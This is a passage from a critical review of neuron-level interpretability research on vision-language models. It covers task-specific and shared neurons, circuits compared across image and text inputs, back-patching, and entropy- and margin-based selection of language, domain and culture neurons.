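The reading and captioning neurons pass the dissociation test. Removing the reading neurons lowers only reading, and removing the captioning neurons lowers captioning while slightly improving reading. The pattern is the same in Qwen, where reading drops by 9.2% and captioning by 7.4%, except that removing the captioning neurons also lowers question answering by 2.4%. Qwen's retrieval neurons fail the test because removing them lowers question answering (2.0%) more than retrieval (1.8%).

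These effects are small. LLaVA's caption score falls 6.2%, from 0.1285 to about 0.1205. Some of the unexplained improvements, such as 3.8% for reading in Qwen, are half as large as the effects of interest, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of how much each group's results vary. Repeating the selection on different halves of the discovery images would show which of these differences are stable.

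### Format or content

To see what the single-task neurons do, Wang, Hu and Jiang looked at one example per task in LLaVA and recorded which words lost the most support when they masked a group of neurons. For reading, the single-task neurons supported words like "transcribe" and "text", while the group shared with question answering supported pieces of the word written in the image. For a caption of a lake scene, the captioning neurons supported "The", "A" and "main", and the shared group supported "boats", "dock" and "lake".

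On this evidence, the task-specific neurons mainly handle the form of the answer and the shared ones supply its content. If so, a group of neurons that passes the dissociation test for reading could be following an instruction to transcribe and have little to do with recognising letters. Four examples are too few to establish this. Rewording the instructions would be a simple test, since neurons for recognising letters should still matter when the prompt is "What does the sign say?" instead of "Transcribe the text".

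The answer format might also explain why question answering and retrieval share such important neurons. The retrieval task is a yes/no question, and many questions in the question-answering dataset have yes/no answers. The retrieval example suggests otherwise, because the shared neurons supported words for things in the picture, such as "trains" and "tracks", while the retrieval-only neurons supported "Yes" and "Match". Analyzing the yes/no questions separately would show how much of the overlap comes from the answer format.

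All the photographs come from a dataset annotated for the writing in its images, which could explain why the group of neurons whose masking most damages captioning includes reading neurons. To test this, the researchers covered the writing. In LLaVA, the drop in captioning performance from masking that group then fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the drop from masking the group shared only by question answering and captioning rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. Qwen showed the same reversal. The neurons that matter for captioning therefore depend on what is in the picture, and a different selection of photographs would have led to different results.

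Wang, Hu and Jiang repeated the group comparison on other datasets and report that the pattern held. The reported drops from masking the most damaging shared groups were 36.50% for question answering, 21.00% for reading, 24.80% for captioning and 5.35% for retrieval. The main comparison gives the same four figures for Qwen when the entire top 1% of neurons is masked on the COCO photographs. A smaller group of neurons tested on different images should not produce identical drops, so this check adds little support until someone explains the match.

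### Which layers the neurons are in

In both models, the top neurons lie mostly in layers 10 to 20 and beyond layer 25. Retrieval neurons peak in the middle layers, while neurons for the other three tasks are more concentrated in the deeper layers. Wang, Hu and Jiang suggest that retrieval relies more on matching the image with the text, which they associate with the middle layers, and that the other tasks rely more on composing an answer.

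The method tends to produce such a pattern. Measuring direct contributions favours neurons in late layers, as the comparison of scores on Pan and colleagues' church photograph suggested. Neurons before the first masked head score zero, and the important heads for retrieval tend to be in earlier layers than those for reading and captioning. The neurons for retrieval can therefore appear in earlier layers only because the heads do. Masking the same heads for all four tasks would show whether the tasks still differ.

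### Strengthening the neurons

If these neurons support a task, adjusting them might improve performance on it. Wang, Hu and Jiang took neurons from the most damaging shared group for each task and learned a separate scaling factor for each neuron, keeping the model's weights frozen. A penalty kept the adjusted model's output close to that of the original model.

| Model | Original average | Scaled random neurons | All selected neurons doubled | Learned scaling |
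|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.640 |

Learning the same number of factors for random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters here. Li and colleagues' work on training selected neurons lacked this comparison. But the gains are modest, at 2.2 points for LLaVA and 1.4 for Qwen. On other datasets, the factors learned from COCO raised the average by 0.5 and 0.3 points, and relearning them on a fifth of the new data raised it by 1.6 and 0.9.

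*From Heads to Neurons* reports stronger significance than its numbers support. It gives p-values below 0.001 for every task in LLaVA, based on 1,000 random resamples of the test set. On question answering, the average gain over the original model was 2.15 points, with a standard deviation of 1.00 across resamples. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, the p-value is about 0.03 for question answering and, by the same calculation, about 0.17 for captioning. But each resample contained only 500 items, and using all 3,000 would make the spread about 2.4 times smaller, so the gains over the original model are probably real.

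The scaling factors differ by task. Testing all four tasks with one task's factors would show whether strengthening shared neurons helps the tasks that share them or improves one but worsens another.

### Can four broad tasks reveal specialists?

Every task used the same photographs, so a difference between the tasks' lists of neurons must come from the instruction, the expected answer or the processing in between. If the reading task had used street signs and the captioning task had used animals, neurons that respond to street scenes could have looked like reading neurons.

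Because every task needs an image, the comparison can't separate neurons for visual information from neurons the model would also use for text alone. The images are all everyday photographs, so the comparison also can't identify neurons that specialise in medical scans or satellite pictures.

Question answering is also too broad to be one skill. Wang, Hu and Jiang note that it includes counting, spatial reasoning and common sense. Suppose 5% of the questions ask for a count, and masking a group of counting neurons makes the model fail half of those it would otherwise answer correctly. If the model does equally well on all types of question, its overall accuracy falls by only 2.5% in relative terms, compared with 1.3% for masking random neurons in Qwen. Overall accuracy would therefore barely show that these neurons specialise in counting. The breadth of question answering could also produce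 the hub, because a task that includes questions about objects, colours and signs will share neurons with any task that involves them.

Han and colleagues studied text-only models on 46 tasks, enough to compare tasks of the same kind as well as tasks of different kinds. The top neurons overlapped by 12.9% within a domain and by 3.0% across domains, and grouping tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. HONES has only one task for each ability, so it can't distinguish neurons for reading in general from neurons for transcribing a word in a blue box.

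*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the top 0.5% of neurons on seven tasks. Removing the neurons common to all seven left task-specific ones. The amount of sharing varied by model. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across tasks, while in GPT-OSS-20B one task had almost no overlap with the others. Results from two VLMs are therefore limited evidence for a general claim that question answering is a hub.

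The results of a comparison can also depend on whether it examines neurons or larger components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared six tasks in text models and found that sets of neurons were specific to their tasks, but sets of larger components were not. Disabling components that appeared in only one task's set often reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on that one. This supports using attention heads only as a guide to individual neurons, as HONES does. It also suggests dividing question answering into counting, colour, position and reading, with several versions of each, before concluding that the most important neurons are shared.

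## Giving a model the same problem as an image and as text

Wang, Hu and Jiang tested different tasks on the same photographs. Other researchers give a model the same task as an image and as text. For example, they have it count the trees in a picture, then count how often the word "tree" occurs in a list, and compare the parts of the model that produce each answer.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, created five tasks of this kind:

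- Counting: how many objects of one type are in a picture or a list of words
- Arithmetic: a calculation such as 10 × 46, typed or shown as black text on a white image
- Ordering: the colour of, say, the third object from the left, in a picture or a sentence listing the colours
- Facts: for example, which sport an athlete plays, given a photograph or a name
- Sentiment: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a picture or a description

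The table shows accuracy in percent, first for text and then for images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Facts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

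Text gives the better result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. But images require more work, because the model has to find the trees that a list already names. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) pairs each image with a sentence stating the same fact, so its text requires even less work. On its counting questions, models scored 60.4% from the sentence and 2.8% from the image. Some of the difference between the neurons used for each format may therefore come from the extra recognition that images require.

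### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out a model's computation for a task. Nikankin and colleagues treat each attention head or feed-forward neuron at a particular token position as a component, so one neuron at two positions counts as two components.

Researchers can find a circuit by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts with different answers, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

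Suppose one list contains two trees and another contains three. On the two-tree list, the logit of "2" is 4 higher than that of "3". A neuron at the last position has an activation of 1 on the two-tree list and 3 on the three-tree list. When a researcher runs the two-tree list with the neuron set to 3, the difference between the logits falls from 4 to 2.5, so the neuron's effect is 1.5. As with Han and colleagues' score, a neuron with the same activation on both lists has an effect of 0.

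Patching also works in the opposite direction. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the image tokens that a VLM can only guess, then restores one component at a time and measures how much of the correct answer's lead returns.

A VLM has too many components to patch separately, so Nikankin and colleagues estimate each effect by multiplying the difference in activation by a gradient. To avoid relying on the gradient at a single point, they average it along a straight line between the two inputs, a technique from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). If the gradients at five points are −0.5, −0.6, −0.75, −0.9 and −1.0, their average is −0.75, so an activation difference of size 2 gives an estimated effect of size 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

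The researchers then keep the highest-scoring components and replace all the others with their activations from the other prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (lead with only the circuit − lead with nothing kept) / (lead in the full model − lead with nothing kept)

If the leads are 2.6, −4 and 4 respectively, F = 6.6 / 8 = 0.825. For each task and format, Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. These circuits contain between 1% and 20% of the components, and the image circuits are usually larger than the text circuits.

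### Different components, similar work

Nikankin and colleagues split each prompt into the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the question, and the last position, where the model produces its answer. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either, then rescaled it so that 0 means the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the circuits are identical. They averaged the scores for heads and neurons, so the result doesn't measure neurons alone.

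The text and image circuits overlapped by 18% on average. The overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last position. The low figure for the question is surprising because its wording is almost the same in both formats. The pattern also held in Gemma-3, whose decoder learned from images during pretraining, so it isn't only a result of attaching an image encoder to an already trained text model.

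This measure can make circuits look more separate than they are. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 38% means they share about 55% of their components, and an overlap of 12% means they share about 21%. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap. In Qwen2-VL, the ordering circuit contains 2% of components for text and 8% for images. If those percentages refer to the same total, the overlap could not exceed 25% even if the image circuit contained the entire text circuit. Across the 15 pairs, this limit would average about 40%. The limit may be higher at the question and the last position, since the image circuits are probably larger mainly because of their many image tokens.

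A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline within one format, which also affected Fu and colleagues' comparison. Circuits can differ considerably even when everything is text:

- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits.
- In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two scoring methods applied to the same task selected sets of neurons that overlapped by only 16%. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example.
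- Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact patching scores vary widely between similar inputs.

An overlap of 12% between formats may therefore be no lower than the overlap between two wordings of a text question.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether parts of the circuits are interchangeable. They replaced the question components of the text circuit with those of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on text prompts, then did the reverse. Faithfulness remained high compared with swapping in random components. Exchanging the components at the last position gave a similar result, but exchanging the data components did no better than using random ones.

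The exchange only changes which components keep their normal activations, and doesn't transfer any activations from an image to a text prompt. The result therefore shows that the components selected for images at the question and the last position can also support the text task. The low overlap there matters less as a result, because the rankings may have picked different neurons from a large group that can perform the same function. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* gives more direct evidence that the formats share functions, since a task representation taken from text examples can make the model perform that task on an image.

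### Feeding later image vectors back into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues found that, in later layers, the vectors at the image tokens become more similar to those of the matching text. They suspected that this happens too late, after the image information has already passed to the rest of the prompt. The patching results for LLaVA in *Too Late to Recall* fit this explanation.

They therefore ran each image prompt twice. In the first run, they recorded the image vectors at a later layer, and in the second they inserted those vectors at an earlier layer, a technique called back-patching. For counting in Gemma-3, moving the vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

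Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment, the average would be about 3.7 points. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard visual question-answering dataset, the gains were 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma-3.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each task and reported the best. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the layers, so some of the improvement may be luck. Choosing the layers on half of the images and testing on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

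The gain could also come from extra computation, since the image passes through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But text accuracy often had little room to improve, since it was already about 99% for arithmetic in two of the models and above 97% for sentiment in all three. VQAv2 doesn't help with this question because its images have no matching text versions.

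### Where image and text processing diverge

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, propose that VLMs use most of their layers to process text, while the image vectors hardly change until the model retrieves visual information near the end. They worked mainly with PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer VLM from Google, and asked it how many objects were in an image.

To test their idea, they copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Copying the image vectors gave a divergence of 0.20, and copying the text vectors gave 34.23. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the divergence was 0.01 for image vectors and 11.36 for text vectors.

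This design makes a large difference almost inevitable. The text positions include the last one, so replacing its late vector with an early one erases most of the computation of the answer. The image vectors in the final layers can barely affect the answer, so replacing them would change little even if they had changed greatly since layer 4. The experiment shows that the answer barely depends on the late image vectors, which is consistent with *Too Late to Recall*, but it doesn't show that those vectors stay the same.

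Other results suggest that image vectors do change across layers. In PaliGemma-3B itself, the similarity between image vectors in successive layers falls to about 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and several such steps can add up to a large change. Back-patching would also have little effect if early and late image vectors were nearly identical. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) shows in experiments with three VLMs that performance on images depends mainly on the intermediate layers.

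The path from image to answer also varies by task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used patching to trace it in Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA models. For questions about relations between objects, information moves from the image to the words of the question and then to the last position. For questions about recognising an object, information in InternVL3.5-4B skips the words of the question. Comparing question neurons between formats may therefore give different results for relations and recognition.

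Shanbhag and colleagues also switched off the attention heads that attend most to image tokens. They used another VLM, Gemma-3-12B, to judge whether PaliGemma's captions and answers were accurate.

| Heads switched off | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

With 100 to 200 samples, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the fall from 83% to 66% for captions is probably real. Performance on question answering did not fall. Shanbhag and colleagues describe the results as causal evidence that removing these heads harms accuracy, which is true only for captions. They report no comparison with random heads and no test on text alone, so even the caption result doesn't show that the heads are specific to images.

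### Neurons shared by a text model and a VLM

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with related text-only models on multi-step reasoning, which they call "inference". The text models solved word problems from GSM8K, and the VLMs solved geometry problems with diagrams from Geo3K. Each recorded input also included the model's own written solution.

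The study defines a "neuron" as a single row or column of a feed-forward matrix or of an attention query, key or value matrix. It counts a neuron as active if removing it changes the model's final output vector by at least a set threshold, and keeps the neurons that are active on every input.

In practice, they measured the change in the output of the neuron's own layer, because this is much faster. For a feed-forward neuron, the measurement reduces to the size of its contribution to the residual stream, aₙvₙoₙ. The method therefore selects neurons that consistently make large contributions, whether or not they affect the answer.

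| VLM | Text model | Shared neurons | Share of neurons in either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

More than half of the neurons are shared in four of the five pairs. Most of the shared neurons are in the key matrices, which help determine how much attention each token receives, so we can infer little about feed-forward neurons from this result.

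The models in a pair are also generally built from the same text model, so many neurons started with the same weights in both. Some overlap would remain even if the VLM's training on images had no effect on how it reasons. Running both models on film reviews would be a useful control. If the overlap were again around 70%, then the overlap would have little to do with reasoning.

Cui and colleagues removed the shared neurons from three VLMs. Scores fell to zero on every benchmark, including POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. A model that always said "yes" would get many of those questions right, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and matrices did less damage, lowering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score from 86.2 to 75.9. The shared neurons are clearly necessary, but Cui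 and colleagues also call them specific to inference, and the collapse on simple perception tasks contradicts that. The five neurons that break LLaVA cause a similar general failure.

They also amplified individual neurons and recorded which words the model then produced most often. GPT-4o classified these words as mathematical for 96.3% of neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the prompts were mathematics problems, as in the rest of the analysis, many of the words would be mathematical whichever neuron they amplified. Amplifying random neurons would provide the missing baseline.

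### Transferring weights through the shared neurons

Cui and colleagues used the shared neurons to transfer reasoning ability from a text model to a VLM without further training. For each weight matrix, they calculate

Δ = W_text − W_VLM

They simplify Δ to its r most important components, giving Δ⁽ʳ⁾, and update only the shared neurons:

W_new = W_VLM + β × mask(Δ⁽ʳ⁾)

The mask sets the change to zero for all other neurons, and β, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the update.

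On one measure from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 37.5 to 42.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 50.8 to 55.5. The other three VLMs' scores changed by less than one point. On ScienceQA, the 3B model improved from 52.5 to 75.1, but the 7B model improved only from 54.5 to 55.4. Perception scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

These gains don't show that the choice of neurons matters. Cui and colleagues also tried other ways of merging the weights of the shared neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple linear merge scored higher on the same MathVista measure (44.1) and on ScienceQA (56.4), but lower on the broader MMMU test. They don't report merging an equal number of random neurons, which would test whether the shared ones are a better place to transfer reasoning.

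### Do the two overlap figures conflict?

An overlap of 18% between formats and one of 48% to 74.5% between models can both be correct, because they measure different things.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Image and text prompts in one VLM | A VLM and a related text model |
| Problems | The same tasks in both formats | Different problems for each model |
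| Components | Attention heads and feed-forward neurons | Rows and columns of attention and feed-forward matrices |
| Selection | Estimated effect on the answer, averaged over prompts | Large contribution on every input |
| Cutoff | Smallest set with faithfulness above 0.8 | A fixed threshold |
| Adjustment for chance | Yes | No |

The selection method probably matters most. If a neuron makes the same large contribution on every input, Cui and colleagues would select it in both models, while Nikankin and colleagues would give it a score of zero because patching doesn't change its contribution. A neuron that is active only when the model counts trees in a list could be in the text circuit, but Cui and colleagues would exclude it because they require neurons to be active on every input. A VLM could therefore use the same always-active neurons for both formats and different neurons for the details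 of each problem.

The written solutions probably also increased the overlap that Cui and colleagues found. Although the VLM received a diagram, much of its recorded activity, like the text model's, came from reading typed mathematics. Nikankin and colleagues found the least overlap at the positions that hold the image or its text equivalent. Measuring overlap separately for the image tokens, the typed problem and the written solution in Cui and colleagues' experiment would show whether it is also lowest for the image there.

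Researchers could compare the figures directly by applying both selection methods to one VLM, using Nikankin and colleagues' paired prompts and counting only feed-forward neurons. If Cui and colleagues' method gave a high overlap and Nikankin and colleagues' method gave a low one, the difference would come from the method. If both gave a low overlap, Cui and colleagues' high figures would more likely come from the models' common origin, the written solutions or the attention matrices.

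## Tests for neurons specialised in domains, cultures and emotions

Some neurons in a decoder might serve mainly images or mainly text, and others might specialise in a domain, culture or emotion, such as X-rays, Japan or anger. Researchers can look for the second kind with methods from studies of modality-specific neurons, and often do, but evidence for one kind of specialisation gives little reason to expect the other.

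Image tokens and text tokens differ at every position, so a neuron's activation can distinguish them without depending on what the picture shows. Photographs from two countries differ in far fewer places. For example, street photographs from Bulgaria and Romania both show mostly sky, asphalt and parked cars. If the questions are all in English, the text tokens are also similar.

Suppose 30 of a photograph's 576 image tokens cover something typical of Bulgaria, such as a shop sign, and a neuron is active on half of those tokens and on 5% of all others. Its activation probability is then about 7.3% for photographs like this one and 5% for photographs with nothing typical of Bulgaria. A neuron that separates images from text would probably show a much larger difference. The Bulgaria neuron could matter for questions about the country but be hard to find by averaging over tokens.

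Methods for finding modality-specific neurons can also test for culture-specific neurons, because they only need inputs sorted into groups, and a researcher can sort the inputs by country instead of modality.

### An entropy score from research on languages

Many of these studies start from a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find neurons specific to one language in text-only models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the formula. If rₖ is a neuron's activation probability on text in language k, its share for that language and its entropy are

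qₖ = rₖ / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

With seven languages, a neuron active in only one has an entropy of 0, and a neuron equally active in all of them has an entropy of ln 7, or about 1.95. Low entropy means high selectivity. The formula uses only the shares, so activation probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10% give the same entropy as 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Researchers may therefore filter out rarely active neurons before ranking the rest.

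Like activation probability, the entropy score ignores how strong the activations are. For example, a neuron's activation might always be between 1 and 2 on English text and between 4 and 5 on Japanese text. Its entropy would be as high as possible because it is positive on every token in both languages, even though a single activation would reveal the language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead measures how much the distributions of activations for different languages overlap. In the text model Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the neurons that the entropy score assigned to English did no measurable damage to English. Intervening on those selected by overlap reduced the geometric mean probability of the correct next token in English Wikipedia text to about 23% of its previous value.

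In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object that a model may not need the neurons that are most active in a language. They masked neurons in Llama-2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Masking a language's low-entropy neurons lowered the score in that language by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the Vietnamese score rose by 1.1 points. Masking these neurons also had little effect when the chat version of the model wrote longer answers.

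Le and Li's own method works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons in each layer. It then favours neurons whose credit in one language comes mostly from a few inputs. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on each test.

| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, by entropy | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| English, by CRANE | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
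| Chinese, by CRANE | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, to match the Chinese set | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

These results support the criticism of the entropy score, but they are weak evidence for language-specific neurons. Masking the Vietnamese set harms Vietnamese performance most, but it also lowers the English score by 10.6 points. Masking the Chinese set harms Chinese performance less than masking random neurons does, which contradicts Le and Li's statement that CRANE is more selective than random masking in every setting.

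### Five visual domains

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy score to VLMs. They compared everyday photographs (VQAv2), medical images (PMC-VQA), documents (DocVQA), driving scenes (LingoQA) and remote-sensing images, which are taken from above (RS-VQA). They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, which both use a version of Vicuna-7B as the decoder. In each part of each model, they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then assigned each one to every domain where its activation probability exceeded a threshold.

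One study counted domain-specific neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's decoder and found 2,120 for remote sensing, 1,536 for driving, 915 for medicine, 683 for everyday scenes and 423 for documents. These counts add up to 5,677, but the study labelled only 1% of the decoder's neurons, about 3,520, as domain-specific. Each of these neurons therefore belongs to at least 1.6 of the five domains on average.

Some of these neurons may not respond to the domain. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of image tokens and 5% of text tokens, whatever the picture shows. If image tokens make up 95% of the input in one dataset and 60% in another, its activation probability is 38% in the first and 26% in the second. The entropy score would count this as a domain preference, although the neuron's activity depends only on whether a token is image or text. The driving dataset is especially hard to compare with the others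 because each question comes with several images and the prompt includes a description of the model's role. Calculating activation probabilities separately for image and text tokens would remove part of the problem.

Huo and colleagues then switched off each domain's neurons and tested the model on that domain. The table gives the scores with the model intact, with the neurons switched off in the decoder only, and with them switched off throughout the model.

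| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT: intact / decoder / all parts | InstructBLIP: intact / decoder / all parts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 / 75.7 / 73.5 | 66.1 / 67.1 / 68.6 |
| Medicine | 34.4 / 34.5 / 34.5 | 28.1 / 32.6 / 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 / 24.2 / 24.2 | 20.6 / 24.2 / 18.0 |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 / 41.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 35.5 / 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 / 59.0 / 57.0 | 24.0 / 24.4 / 23.8 |

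The decoder shows little sign of depending on these neurons. Removing them from InstructBLIP's decoder raised the score in every domain, and in LLaVA-NeXT only the remote sensing score fell by more than a point (1.5 points). The 4-point fall after removing them from all parts of the model could be due to general damage, because Huo and colleagues didn't test how removing one domain's neurons affected the other domains.

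The driving scores are also doubtful. When Huo and colleagues removed the driving neurons from LLaVA-NeXT's projection, the vectors in the decoder's last layer stayed the same to the precision reported, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Removing the neurons for each of the other four domains in the same way left that domain's score unchanged. InstructBLIP has the same two driving scores, 20.6 with its decoder neurons intact and 24.2 with them removed. This suggests a mistake or a difference in how the intact models were evaluated.

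Huo and colleagues conclude that VLMs underuse domain-specific information, because removing domain neurons changes the last layer's vectors considerably but hardly affects accuracy. In LLaVA-NeXT, however, almost all of this change comes from removing neurons in the vision encoder. Removing the decoder's domain neurons changes the vectors by at most 0.1%, while removing as many random neurons as there are domain neurons in all parts of the model combined changes them by 8% to 33%.

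Huo and colleagues proposed three stages of processing based on the layers where domain neurons occur. In the first layers, the decoder brings image vectors closer to its representation of words, and the number of domain neurons peaks. In the next stage, it processes the content in a more general form, and the number falls. The number rises again near the output, where the decoder prepares an answer.

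As further evidence for the three stages, they applied the logit lens to each layer and measured how evenly the probability was spread over possible next words. The probability was widely spread in early layers, concentrated in the middle ones and slightly more spread out again at the end. The spread was always wider for image tokens than for text tokens. These results fit the three stages, but they also fit many other accounts in which a model gradually settles on an answer. The measure is particularly hard to interpret for image tokens, since the model doesn't have to write a word at those positions.

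### Choosing neurons for 25 cultures

In a study that appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test for culture neurons in VLMs. They used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from 39 pairs of countries and languages. One question shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, and asks at which festival people usually eat it. Zhao and colleagues merged the Indian pairs into one group, the Indonesian pairs into another and the Spanish-language pairs into a third, which left 25 cultural groups. They also used English translations of every question so that they wouldn't mistake language neurons for culture neurons.

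The researchers recorded activations on 5,178 questions, counting only those the model answered correctly, and tested the masks on another 5,196. Each mask removed 1% of the decoder's neurons, or about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also tested Pangea-7B, which its developers trained for many languages and regions, and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B.

Zhao and colleagues also introduced a selection method called ConAct, short for Contrastive Activation Margin. It assigns each neuron to the culture with the highest activation probability and scores it by the margin over the second highest:

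score = P₁ − P₂

Two invented neurons show how this differs from entropy.

| | Culture A | Culture B | Culture C | Entropy | ConAct margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

Neuron 1's shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 0.95. Neuron 2's are about 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03, which give 0.82. The entropy score ranks neuron 2 first because it is nearly inactive for culture C, while ConAct ranks neuron 1 first because culture A stands out from both of the others.

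The better choice of neuron depends on the goal. Removing neuron 2 would probably affect A and B alike, so it is poorly suited to damaging A alone. But if A and B are Bulgaria and Romania, neuron 2 might respond to Orthodox churches, and ConAct would miss this neuron. Such sharing can be common among language neurons. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, 57.6% of the neurons associated with Chinese belonged to a group shared with Japanese.

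Another method in the comparison, mean activation difference, scores a neuron by how far its activation probability for a culture is from its average over all cultures, whether above or below. In the example, neuron 2 scores 0.18 for culture C, higher than neuron 1's 0.13 for A. The method would therefore favour neuron 2 as a neuron for C because it is so inactive there.

ConAct assigns every neuron to one culture, even if the margin is tiny. With 25 cultures, each has 4% of the neurons on average, and the mask contains the top quarter of those. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation of a neuron's activation probability across cultures averages 0.015, so most margins must be far smaller than the 0.20 in the example.

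### What happened when the researchers removed them

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the culture used to select the neurons and then on the other cultures.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConAct | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |
| Mean activation difference | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
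| Entropy | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
| Activation probability | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |

In Qwen and Pangea, the neurons that ConAct selects for a culture clearly matter more for that culture than for others. Masking them also changes 12.6% of Qwen's answers about that culture and 4.3% of its answers about others, slightly fewer than the 4.7% that a random mask changes.

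The drops amount to only a few questions per culture. The median group has 142 test questions, so Qwen would get about eight more wrong after losing that culture's neurons and about one more wrong after losing another culture's. The corresponding figures are about six and one for Pangea, and about two and one for LLaVA.

Chance could account for much of a drop this small in a single culture. In LLaVA, ConAct's masks change about 14 of 142 answers about the matching culture. If ten of those changes are between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to be in either direction, the net change in correct answers has a standard deviation of about three questions, or 2.2 percentage points. Averaging over 25 cultures reduces this to about 0.45 points. LLaVA's gap of 0.76 points between the matching culture and the others is less than twice that, so it could plausibly be chance. Qwen's gap of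 4.88 points is about nine times the chance variation estimated in the same way.

The two models with clear effects, Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL, are closely related. Pangea's decoder comes from Qwen2-7B, the direct predecessor of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL. The results are therefore closer to one success and one uncertain case than to two successes out of three.

Zhao and colleagues predicted part of this difference. Before the ablations, they counted the neurons whose standard deviation across cultures was larger than their mean activation probability. These made up 12.3% of neurons in Qwen and 9.6% in Pangea, but 0.03% in LLaVA. They expected ConAct to help most in models with many such neurons and to resemble mean activation difference in the others, which is roughly what happened.

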